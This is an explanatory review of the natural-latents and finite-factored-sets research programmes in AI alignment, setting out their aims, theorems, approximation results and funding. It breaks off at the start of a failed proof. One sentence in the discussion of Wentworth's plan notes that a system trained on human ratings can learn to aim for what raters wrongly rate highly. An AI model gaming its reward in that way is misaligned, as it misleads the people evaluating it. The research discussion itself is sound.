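# What natural latents and factored sets have delivered for AI alignment

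## What did these two research programmes set out to do?

Natural latents and finite factored sets are two mathematical theories about how a mind's model of the world divides into concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents, and Scott Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Both theories grew out of AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what people want. Wentworth and Lorell hope to translate between an AI's concepts and human ones. Garrabrant wanted an account of cause, time and agency that still works when one description of the world is much coarser than another.

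### Same predictions, different concepts

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A machine prints a 0 or a 1 in blue or green ink. Digit and colour vary independently, and blue is more common than green. One observer tracks the digit and the colour, while another tracks the digit and whether the symbol is "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. Each can work out everything the other knows, and they predict the next printout equally well. But the second observer has no variable for colour, so a search of its memory for "blue" would find nothing.

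An observer's world model is the internal representation it uses to predict its environment, and its ontology is the set of variables in which it expresses that model. The two observers agree on every prediction but have different ontologies, since one uses digit and colour and the other uses digit and grue. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit W. V. O. Quine with popularizing the general point that two models can make exactly the same falsifiable predictions with radically different internal structures. This also applies to AI systems, because engineers mostly train and test them on their outputs. A network can predict text about trees and people well without any internal part that corresponds to what a person means by "tree".

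In practice, the mismatch seems much milder than Quine's argument allows. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could not do without already having a short list of things it might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell accept that minds often converge on the same concepts, but they object that nobody can say when convergence is guaranteed, which an engineer relying on an AI's concept of "harm" would want to know.

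### The mathematics both programmes use

Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and flips it twice, and you see only the flips. The kind of coin is a latent variable, because you never observe it but it explains the flips. A head on the first flip raises the probability of a second head from 50% to 82%. The flips are conditionally independent given the kind of coin, meaning that if you already knew the kind, you would learn nothing more about the second flip from the first.

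A Bayes net is a diagram of such facts. Here it has an arrow from the kind of coin to each flip and no arrow between the flips, which stands for the equation

P(kind, flip 1, flip 2) = P(kind) × P(flip 1 | kind) × P(flip 2 | kind).

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The second flip has an entropy of 1 bit before you see the first, and 0.68 bits on average afterwards. The difference of 0.32 bits is the mutual information between the flips, which is how much seeing one reduces your uncertainty about the other on average.

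The KL divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)) measures how badly a probability distribution Q approximates the true distribution P, and it is zero only if the two match. If someone wrongly models the two flips as independent fair coins, the divergence is 0.32 bits. This equals the flips' mutual information, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and one in which the variables are independent. Wentworth and Lorell use these quantities to make "approximately" precise. A Bayes net holds to within ε bits if the divergence between the true distribution and the net's version of it is at most ε. Y is nearly a function of X if little entropy remains in Y once X is known.

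Information theory is also their model of what a good definition looks like. Wentworth (2023), in *The Plan*, imagines engineers who build a secure device and check that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary then recovers the secrets from fourth-order statistics, which correlation does not capture. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information instead, the adversary could have learned nothing from the radio signal. Wentworth wants definitions of "tree", "agent" or "copy" that are as robust as mutual information. He does not need them to be exact, because if a stated objective is within ε of what you want everywhere, optimizing it gets you within 2ε of the best achievable result. The disasters come from objectives that are close in familiar cases and far off in others.

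### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The claim behind natural latents predates the theorems. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split it into three parts. Abstractability is the claim that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, a gear contains many atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries.

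Wentworth's main physical reason for expecting small summaries is chaos. If perfectly elastic balls bounce around in a box, any small uncertainty about where they started grows until the only usable facts left are the ones that never change: the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. Even a superintelligence would be left with only these facts if its measurements were slightly imperfect. This is a good argument for gases, but it is less obvious how far it applies to concepts like "fairness" or "contract", where no such simple quantities are conserved.

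Some of the three claims could also hold while others fail. The world might be easy to summarize while people, for reasons of history or biology, divide it up in some other way. Wentworth called abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims, expected convergence to need theorems as well as experiments, and said that the tools for testing the hypothesis did not yet exist. He proposed to build them. The plan was to simulate a physical system in detail, compute which information reaches distant parts of it, and then train networks on the simulation to see whether they learned the same summaries. The end product would be an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in an environment and outputs its natural concepts in a standard form. The final test would be to apply it to the real world and check whether it output recognizable objects.

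This matters for alignment because people care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their world models, and have no preferences about quantum fields. They also care about the things themselves. Someone who plants a tree wants it to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. An AI that is to serve human values therefore needs some way to connect the latent variable in a person's head to the thing it represents in the world.

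### Wentworth's plan

Wentworth's original strategy, *The Plan* (2021), was to sort out basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. He gave it better than even odds of working in time. The 2023 version also starts by sorting out basic confusions, now about abstraction as well as agency, but the later steps differ. The improved understanding should make interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) work and generalize robustly. Researchers would then look through the AI's concepts for a good alignment target and "retarget the search", which means finding the AI's general problem-solving process and pointing it at that target, written in the AI's internal language.

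Wentworth does not expect events to follow this exact path, so he looks for problems that block many different paths, which he thinks are likely to block unforeseen ones too. He gives the analogy of someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940, who would benefit from being good at prototyping and at measuring fields inside materials, whichever design eventually worked. He thinks the common obstacle in alignment is abstraction.

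The case is clearest for interpretability. Researchers have tried treating single neurons, directions in activation space, or simple components of weight matrices as a network's units of representation. These units keep turning out to be polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Wentworth thinks this happens because people pick units that are easy to measure, when the right units have to be discovered. Many people instead conclude that networks are just messy. Wentworth made a similar mistake as a student, when he argued that evolved organisms need not be understandable. He changed his mind partly because of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, which is full of legible structure. The human side needs work too, since a translation is only useful if people reliably understand the result.

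Wentworth finds the same obstacle in other problems. To recognise a bacterium reproducing in a simulation of low-level physics, you need a definition of "copy" that allows for atoms being out of place, and he thinks finding that definition is about 80% of the problem. He also guesses that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise versions of intuitive concepts, so if alignment depends on better philosophy, it also depends on progress on abstraction.

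This argument about priorities is fairly persuasive if you accept that guessing at units will keep failing, but it gives no reason to think the problem is solvable. Wentworth also doesn't think shared concepts would be enough. He puts the chance of "alignment by default", in which an AI picks up human-like concepts and ordinary reward training does the rest, at roughly 10%. He expects the AI to learn the concepts but distrusts the reward, because human raters make systematic errors and a system trained on their ratings can learn to aim for what they wrongly rate highly.

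The 2023 plan divides the theoretical work in two. The first part, which includes natural latents, asks which structures in an environment are natural abstractions. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and that can be worked out from any single part, as temperature can from any chunk of a gas at equilibrium. The second part asks which structures inside a trained system are its natural units. Wentworth looked to singular learning theory for this part, a branch of statistics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its low-error solutions. In 2023 he hoped for a "grand theorem" joining the two parts, which would show that structures inside a system under selection pressure tend to line up with natural abstractions outside it. Translation between a network and a person would then rest on proof. Even a complete theory of natural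 latents would cover only the environment's half of that theorem.

### Garrabrant's aims

Garrabrant started from causation. Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference takes a list of variables and their joint probabilities and looks for Bayes nets, with arrows read as causes, that fit the pattern of independence in the data. Sometimes every net that fits has an arrow pointing the same way, so a cause can be identified from correlation alone. Garrabrant admires the theory greatly, but in his introductory talk, MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he accused it of cheating, because the phrase "given a collection of variables" skips over much of the work, which is choosing the variables. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom is reasoning with the wrong variables, and Pearl's method won't reveal the mistake. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, introduced the idea to readers by way of deep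 learning, where a network learns useful features from data without anyone listing them first.

Garrabrant proposed to start with only a set of possible worlds and probabilities over them, and to count every way of sorting the worlds as a variable. Digit, colour and grue then have equal status at the start. But many of these variables are exact functions of others (digit and colour together determine grue), and the basic form of Pearl's method cannot infer causes among variables related this way. Abstraction raises the same problem, since a coarse description is a function of a finer one. So a theory that isn't given a list of variables has to handle determinism and abstraction too. A factored set does this by writing the possible worlds as a product of independent factors, from which everything else is computed.

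Garrabrant's larger goal was a theory of embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on. A chess player's forecast of the game influences her move, and her move influences the game. If the forecast and the game count as one variable, the causal arrows form a loop, and loops are not allowed in Pearl's diagrams. Garrabrant proposed treating the forecast as a coarse version of what later happens, one that can come earlier in time than the detailed version. In the talk, he said he was most excited about using factored sets instead of causal graphs to model situations like this, more than about extracting factored sets from data.

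The link to existing AI systems was looser. In the podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan (2021) asked how the work might reduce existential risk. Garrabrant said the strongest case was that it is also a theory of "conceptual inference". It offers a statistical reason to treat colour as basic and grue as derived, and overseers who want to know what a system is optimizing for need to know which concepts it uses. Filan objected that working out which concepts are good is a different problem from working out which ones a system is using. Garrabrant answered that neurons might be derived from a network's real variables, as grue is from colour, which is close to Wentworth's later complaint about chosen units. But he did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly to networks, and said he had stumbled into the conceptual side while working on agency. He also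 had mixed views on how useful the research would be overall, and he warns in his paper that some of its proposed applications will very likely be dead ends.

### People and money

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work in this area. It names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, and lists a later paper on factored spaces by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four others as one of the outputs. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded Wentworth's 2021 project, which he expected to take at least six months. Wentworth and Lorell credit the same fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for their 2025 paper.

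MIRI supported Garrabrant's 2021 paper, though he told Filan that he had spent the previous year thinking largely by himself and that isolation had suited him. MIRI's support ended in June 2024, when he and the rest of its Agent Foundations team left to work independently (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Both programmes have had so few researchers that some ideas may be untested only because nobody got round to them.

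### The stated aims

The founding texts commit the two programmes to four things that one can check:

- Guaranteed translation of concepts. Wentworth and Lorell want conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's, even if the conditions hold only approximately.
- Concepts located in real AI systems. The abstraction thermometer and the 2023 plan both need a method that finds a trained network's own units and matches them to things people recognize. For Garrabrant this was a possible by-product.
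- A target for human values. Wentworth's plan needs something among an AI's concepts that is worth aiming at, and a way to aim the AI at it.
- A theory of causality across levels of abstraction. Garrabrant wanted to infer temporal order without a given list of variables, to allow some variables to be coarse versions of others, and to describe agents that model themselves without causal loops.

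## What do the natural latent theorems prove?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems address the first of these aims, guaranteed translation. They replaced an earlier result of Wentworth's about information and distance, and the shortcomings of that result explain much of the new theorems' form.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) applies the same picture to physics. Heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each layer can pass on only what it received from the one before, so the mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ never rises as n grows. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit, and near that limit each further step loses almost nothing. Any information that survives over a long distance must therefore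 pass almost intact from each layer to the next.

Wentworth also asked what kind of information can do this. Two successive layers hold exactly the same information about M₁ only if some quantity computed from one layer always equals a quantity computed from the other. For a sealed box of gas, the layers are snapshots at successive times, and the quantities are the few that stay constant despite the gas's chaotic motion, such as the total energy.

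The equality only has to hold in the limit. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each copy, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. No copy matches its parent exactly. But the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, because more errors cancel out, and in the long run the average stays about as close to the original length as a single cut would.

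The theorem can't support Wentworth's occasional claim that distant parts of a system interact through a small summary. The appendix to an outside review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), pointed out that the conserved quantity is just the probability distribution you would assign to M₁ after seeing Mₙ, which may be enormously complicated. The theorem holds even for a chain that loses no information. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* reached a similarly modest result for variables with finitely many values. Two layers are equally informative about the start of the chain exactly when any two of their states that can occur together imply the same probabilities for it.

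Wentworth's main complaint was about approximation. The theorem describes what happens at the end of an infinite chain, but it doesn't quantify how much information survives in a finite chain or how nearly the constraint holds there. In *The Plan*, he listed three ways in which natural latents improved on his earlier models. They don't need infinite systems, they handle approximation well, and they work for any probabilistic model, without a causal diagram.

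### Mediation and redundancy

X₁ and X₂ are two observables, and Λ (capital lambda) is a latent. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left in Y once you know X, and I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the mutual information left between X₁ and X₂ once you know Λ.

Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that Λ explains everything they have in common. The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ). For more than two observables, Wentworth and Lorell define it as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the Bayes net with an arrow from Λ to each observable:

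D( P(Λ, X₁, …, Xₙ) ‖ P(Λ) × P(X₁|Λ) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ) ).

With two observables, the two definitions agree.

Λ satisfies redundancy if you can work it out from any one observable alone. In the exact case, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate case, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) must both be at most some small ε, the redundancy error. The colour of a bicycle's frame in a photograph is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it.

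A natural latent satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions. Each is easy to meet without the other. A complete record of X₁ and X₂ is a mediator, but you can't recover it from X₁ alone. A constant is redundant because you can recover it from either variable, but it accounts for none of the dependence between them.

For example, half the coins in the previous section's bag are biased 90% towards heads and half 90% towards tails. The flips are independent given the kind of coin, so the mediation error is zero. If each observable is a single flip, the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, which is large for a latent with only 1 bit of entropy. If each observable is a batch of nine flips, the error falls to about 0.005 bits, because nine flips are almost always enough to identify the kind of coin. The kind of coin is then a very good natural latent.

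### A mediator determines any redundant latent

By Theorem 1, if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redundant latent over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, a mediator carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Since X₁ and X₂ each contain Λ′ in full, Λ′ is part of that shared information, so Λ must carry it too.

With errors included, the theorem for two observables is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

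The left side is your remaining uncertainty about the redundant latent once you know the mediator. The right side is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. The proof takes four steps:

1. H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁). The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after you learn Λ has two parts: what X₁ would resolve, and what would remain even then.
2. H(Λ′|Λ,X₁) ≤ H(Λ′|X₁). On average, knowing more never makes you less certain, so dropping Λ can only raise the uncertainty. This takes care of the second part.
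3. I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂). X₁ is at least as informative about the pair (X₂, Λ′) as it is about Λ′ alone. Its information about the pair is what it tells you about X₂, plus what it adds about Λ′ once you know X₂.
4. I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂). X₁ can't resolve more uncertainty about Λ′ than X₂ left behind.

Adding these up gives the bound. If all three errors are zero, Λ′ is exactly a function of Λ. If they are small, little uncertainty about Λ′ remains once Λ is known, because the bound has no hidden constants that could make it large.

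Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead. They start from the Bayes net with arrows from Λ to X₁ and X₂, then add a copy of Λ′ as a child of each observable. Each copy adds that observable's redundancy error to the total. In the resulting net, the two copies are independent given Λ, which is only possible if Λ fixes their value. With more than two observables, it is enough for Λ′ to be redundant over any two of them.

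They also work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. Λ is the bias, which mediates exactly between the two batches. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second nearly always gives the same answer unless the coin is close to fair.

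You can estimate the size of the exception by hand. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. Carol gave this range a probability of 0.06, and inside it her uncertainty about the median is about 1 bit, so her average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact figure is 0.058.

If you count 0.058 bits as the redundancy error for both batches, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But the first batch has no redundancy error, so counting the two separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits, so this bound is only about 0.02 bits too high.

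The median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. Batches with 510 and 990 heads have the same median but lead to very different predictions for the next batch, so the median is a poor mediator.

### Smallest mediator, largest redundant latent

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, Theorem 1 implies that every other mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator, as any variable that fully explains the connection between the observables contains at least this much information. Because it is a mediator, the same theorem implies that it determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest variable that each observable reveals on its own.

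Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. They are the same variable with different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. In the approximate case, the entropy of each given the other is small, at most the sum of the errors in Theorem 1.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate chunks, each containing a great many molecules. You can estimate the temperature precisely from either chunk, so temperature is approximately redundant. Chaos scrambles everything else, so the chunks are approximately independent given the temperature, provided they aren't too close together. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is also redundant, and you can work it out from the temperature, as the theorem requires. The complete state of the gas between the two chunks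 is a mediator, and it determines the temperature.

The same reasoning works across time, where it does some of what the Telephone Theorem was meant to do. If, after some number of steps, part of a system's state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest has become thoroughly mixed, the unchanged part should be an approximate natural latent between the early and late states. This version needs only two moments and allows a finite error.

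Wentworth and Lorell also think these results help explain why different minds converge on the same concepts. A system has a reason to represent the smallest mediator if its predictions must pass through a narrow internal channel, and to track the largest redundant variable if it must cope with losing any single input. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and have not proved that training or evolution produces such systems.

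### Guaranteed translation

Theorem 2 applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. Alice wants to know whether her latent, Λᴬ, is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent, Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses.

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model. Then Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λᴬ is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent.

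The "if" half is Theorem 1, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. The "only if" half uses the fact that Bob could choose an observable as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because, once you know X₁, nothing is left in it for X₂ to be correlated with. If Alice's guarantee covers the case where Bob chooses X₁, Λᴬ must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally choose X₂, so Λᴬ must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant by definition.

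The result also holds approximately. If Alice can guarantee that at most δ bits of uncertainty remain whichever exact mediator Bob uses, her redundancy error is at most δ. Conversely, if her redundancy error is ε, at most 2ε bits remain, plus Bob's mediation error if his latent isn't an exact mediator.

The proof puts Alice's latent and Bob's into a single probability distribution, although they come from separate models. This is valid in the exact case because Alice's latent is a function of X₁, which Bob's model already includes. In the approximate case, the two models can be combined in many ways, but the bound holds for all of them because each term on its right side involves only one agent's latent.

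The proof also shows that, of Alice's two conditions, the guarantee needs only redundancy. Any redundant latent can be translated, even a constant, which every Bob can compute because it never varies. Alice's mediation condition ensures that her latent captures everything the two parts of the world have in common. So the claim that natural latents are the only translatable ones is true only among latents that fully explain the connection between the observables.

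The guarantee is only that Alice can express her latent in terms of Bob's, and his may contain much that she has no concept for. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this is the more useful direction, because it means the person's concept is somewhere in the AI's model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a similar use in science. If a scientist's concept is natural over two parts of the world, any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains the connection between them must contain the concept, much as general relativity contains Newtonian gravity as a limiting case.

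### The assumptions

Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. The theorem's error terms cover only mediation and redundancy, and even a small disagreement about predictions can sometimes break the guarantee. This is a problem for the intended use, because an advanced AI will probably predict many things better than people do.

They must also agree on how to split this part of the world into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture two regions separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it. The theorem assumes the split, so it is not a reason to expect an AI to divide the world in the same places as a person. Garrabrant's complaint about Pearl, that much of the work is in choosing the variables, applies here too.

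Finally, Bob's latent Λᴮ must mediate between X₁ and X₂, but only according to Bob's own model. The observables don't have to be independent given Λᴮ in reality. Λᴮ can be a collection of variables, even everything inside Bob's head. Including more variables makes the assumption easier to satisfy but weakens the conclusion, because finding Alice's concept might then require reading Bob's entire internal state. If Λᴮ explains only part of the connection between X₁ and X₂, the unexplained part adds to the error bound.

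### When a natural latent exists

Alice can meet all these assumptions and still have no natural latent to translate. In the exact case, redundancy requires a quantity that can always be computed from either observable alone, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint. Mediation requires the observables to be independent given the value of that quantity. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the observables are independent given some deterministic constraint.

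For example, suppose someone picks either a red or a blue pair of fair dice and rolls one in each of two rooms. An observer in each room sees a colour and a number. The colours always match and the numbers are unrelated, so colour is an exact natural latent.

Cases this clean are rare, and *two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why using two measures that information theorists devised in the 1970s. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that two observers can each compute with certainty from what they see. Wyner common information is the smallest amount of information about the observables that a latent can carry while making them independent.

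Wyner showed that the mutual information always lies between these two quantities, and *Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (de Andrade, 2025) extended the result to observers who may reconstruct their data imperfectly. An exact natural latent exists only if the two quantities are equal, which they are not for two flips of a coin from the bag. The Gács–Körner figure is 0 bits, because every combination of heads and tails can occur and so nothing is common to both flips with certainty. The mutual information is 0.32 bits, and a full explanation takes 0.74 bits.

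A little noise is enough to make measures of shared information differ. A fair bit and a perfect copy of it share exactly 1 bit on every measure. If a fresh coin flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information only falls to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner common information drops to zero because all four combinations of values are now possible. Almost any real measurement has at least this much noise, so natural latents are only useful if approximate ones are good enough.

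Approximate natural latents are sometimes very close to exact. With nine flips per batch, every combination of results from the two batches is possible, so the bag of coins has no exact natural latent. But the kind of coin comes within 0.005 bits of being one.

A die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times, is a harder case. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias is a mediator. But if each roll is a separate observable, redundancy fails, because a single roll gives almost no information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell note that any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, which is a weaker kind of redundancy. However, the error bound they can prove grows with the number of observables and is poor for a thousand.

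Grouping the rolls helps. If the first 500 are one observable and the last 500 are the other, each half gives a good estimate of the bias by itself, and the bound adds up the errors for two observables instead of a thousand. Grouping also matters for everyday concepts. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs, but you can't learn how much dogs vary in size from one dog. Two large groups of dogs would give similar estimates of that variation.

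Grouping doesn't remove the error completely. In the calculation in *approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), two people have separate long runs of rolls of the same length. Pooling their data halves the variance of their estimate of the bias, which is worth half a bit of information however long the runs are. So the exact bias has an error of about half a bit even by a lenient measure of redundancy, which counts only what the other person's rolls would add. Wentworth and Lorell's own measure is stricter, and no finite number of rolls can reveal every decimal place of the bias.

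Alice could round the bias so that the two halves of the data nearly always agree on it. But the halves would still be somewhat dependent given the rounded value, so she reduces one error by increasing the other. For two normally distributed variables, this trade-off has an exact solution. When the variables are very strongly correlated, no latent can get both errors below about a fifth of a bit.

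A fifth of a bit is small for a concept that carries ten bits, but large for a yes-or-no question. The obstacle arises when quantities vary continuously, so it should affect temperature as well as the die. It doesn't affect concepts with a few sharply separated values, such as the kind of coin. The theorems are therefore better suited to classifying an animal as a dog or a cat than to judging how fair a contract is, unless fairness turns out to come in distinct kinds.

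### Finding the translation

Even if every condition holds, Theorem 2 shows only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. It gives no method for computing the function and puts no limit on its complexity. For example, Bob's latent could be X₁ scrambled by a one-way permutation, which never sends two inputs to the same output but which nobody can feasibly reverse. The scrambled version would still be a mediator and determine Λᴬ, but Alice would have no practical way to recover her concept from it.

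There is no obvious reason why a trained network would do this, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Wentworth and Lorell accept that, even with the guarantee, two agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. For a neural network, someone must also decide which of its internal quantities to treat as Λᴮ.

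## Do the theorems survive approximation?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems have to hold even when a concept satisfies mediation and redundancy only approximately, and even when two agents disagree slightly about how likely the observations are. The main theorem's error bound covers the first case, but Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents' predictions match exactly, and a person's and an AI's never will.

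### Agents that almost agree

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) showed that two agents can make predictions that are close in KL divergence without having similar natural latents. For example, a line carries a message of a million random bits, where X₁ is what goes in and X₂ is what comes out. X₂ is a copy of X₁ if the line works, and a million random bits unrelated to X₁ if it is broken. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion) to the line being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working.

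Alice's natural latent is the message, X₁. It mediates perfectly, and she can also read it from X₂ unless the line is broken, in which case she is missing a million bits. Her redundancy error is therefore about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or a billionth of a bit. Bob thinks X₁ and X₂ have almost nothing in common, so his natural latent is empty. An empty latent is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are nearly perfect under their owners' models, but Alice can't recover her million-bit latent from Bob's empty one.

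The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would turn one view into the other. More generally, with an n-bit message and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the latents' errors are about n/2ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits, and the latents differ by n bits. If n is the square root of 2ᵏ, raising k makes both latents more natural, but the difference between them grows exponentially with the divergence.

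Fifty bits is arguably not a small disagreement, though. Alice and Bob are nearly certain of opposite things, and seeing both ends of the line once would settle the matter. One commenter pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists model the brain, so a little evidence sometimes should change people's concepts. Another doubted that human experience and an AI's training data differ the way Alice's and Bob's beliefs do. These are good reasons to think the example is unusual, but a guarantee has to cover unusual cases too, and an AI may have seen decisive evidence that its overseers haven't.

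Wentworth and Lorell considered replacing KL divergence with a measure under which Alice's and Bob's distributions would be far apart. They were reluctant because KL fits well with information theory and they hoped to connect their work to thermodynamics. They also considered defining natural latents over a single true distribution of the environment, which both agents would try to approximate. Their third idea was to require that a latent stay natural when an agent updates its beliefs.

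Such a latent is easy to find in this example. It equals the message if the line works and is blank if the line is broken. It mediates perfectly for both agents, and each can work it out from either end with an error of less than a ten-trillionth of a bit, so it is better than both of their original latents. The agents still disagree about whether it is blank, but they agree on what each value means. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proved a more general result: if a latent stays approximately natural as the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is approximately natural over each of those distributions. But the original definition doesn't require Bob to choose this latent over an empty one.

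### Building a latent by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell's *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) also gave a general recipe for constructing a latent. Suppose there are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. For each batch, the recipe uses the other two to draw a plausible value of the bias, then simulates 500 new rolls with that value. The three simulated batches together are the latent. Each real batch contains information about the bias plus its own noise. The simulation replaces that noise with fresh noise, so the simulated batches have roughly only the bias in common with the real ones.

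The recipe doesn't always find the best natural latent. But for three or more observables, Wentworth and Lorell gave a proof that its errors exceed those of any other natural latent by at most a constant factor. A bad result therefore implies that no good natural latent exists. They tried the recipe on 24 noisy measurements of a normally distributed quantity. The resampled latent had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, compared with 0 and 2.14 for the hidden quantity itself. Their bounds multiply the errors by 9 and 7, so this result rules out only latents whose errors are all below about 0.13 bits.

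For the million-bit line, the recipe gives Alice the message with a tiny chance of noise, and gives Bob noise with a tiny chance of the message. These latents still differ by about a million bits, but given the latent's value, Alice's and Bob's predictions about X₁ and X₂ differ by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound, which they called mediocre, grows with the number of variables. It limits only how far the agents can disagree about what a latent implies, and doesn't ensure that either agent's latent is a function of the other's.

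### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent deterministic if it meets the redundancy condition used so far, that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both small. A stochastic natural latent has to meet only a weaker condition, that I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) are both small. This means that once you know one observable, learning the other gives you almost no more information about Λ.

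In the previous section's example of the red and blue dice, colour is a deterministic natural latent. If you combine it with an unrelated coin flip, the result is still a stochastic natural latent but no longer a deterministic one, because neither observer can learn anything about the flip from what they see. The exact bias of a die is similar, because its later decimal places are effectively noise to anyone who sees only the rolls.

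*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) explains that deterministic latents are easier to work with because they are approximately unique. Theorems 1 and 2 are about deterministic latents. An earlier version of the paper used stochastic latents, which Wentworth and Lorell said gave a less satisfying guarantee and needed an ugly caveat throughout. Dropping stochastic latents would lose no generality if every system that has one also has a deterministic latent that is nearly as good.

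This is true in the exact case, because even a stochastic latent then requires a deterministic constraint like the matching colours, and the quantity that always matches is a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the same holds approximately, ideally with errors only two or three times as large. In May, they offered another $500 for a proof of the stronger result that any two observables have a maximal redundant latent, meaning one that contains almost everything in any other redundant latent. A good enough proof of this would have earned both prizes.

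### The failed proof

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had solved the April problem themselves. Their proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, relied on a result in another post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. This time they resampled the latent instead of the observables. Given a latent Λ, you discard it and draw a replacement, Λ′, using only X₂. Once you know X₂, X₁ tells you nothing more about Λ′, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. They claimed that if both of the original redundancy errors were at most ε, the other condition would hold to within 9ε. The argument had three steps:

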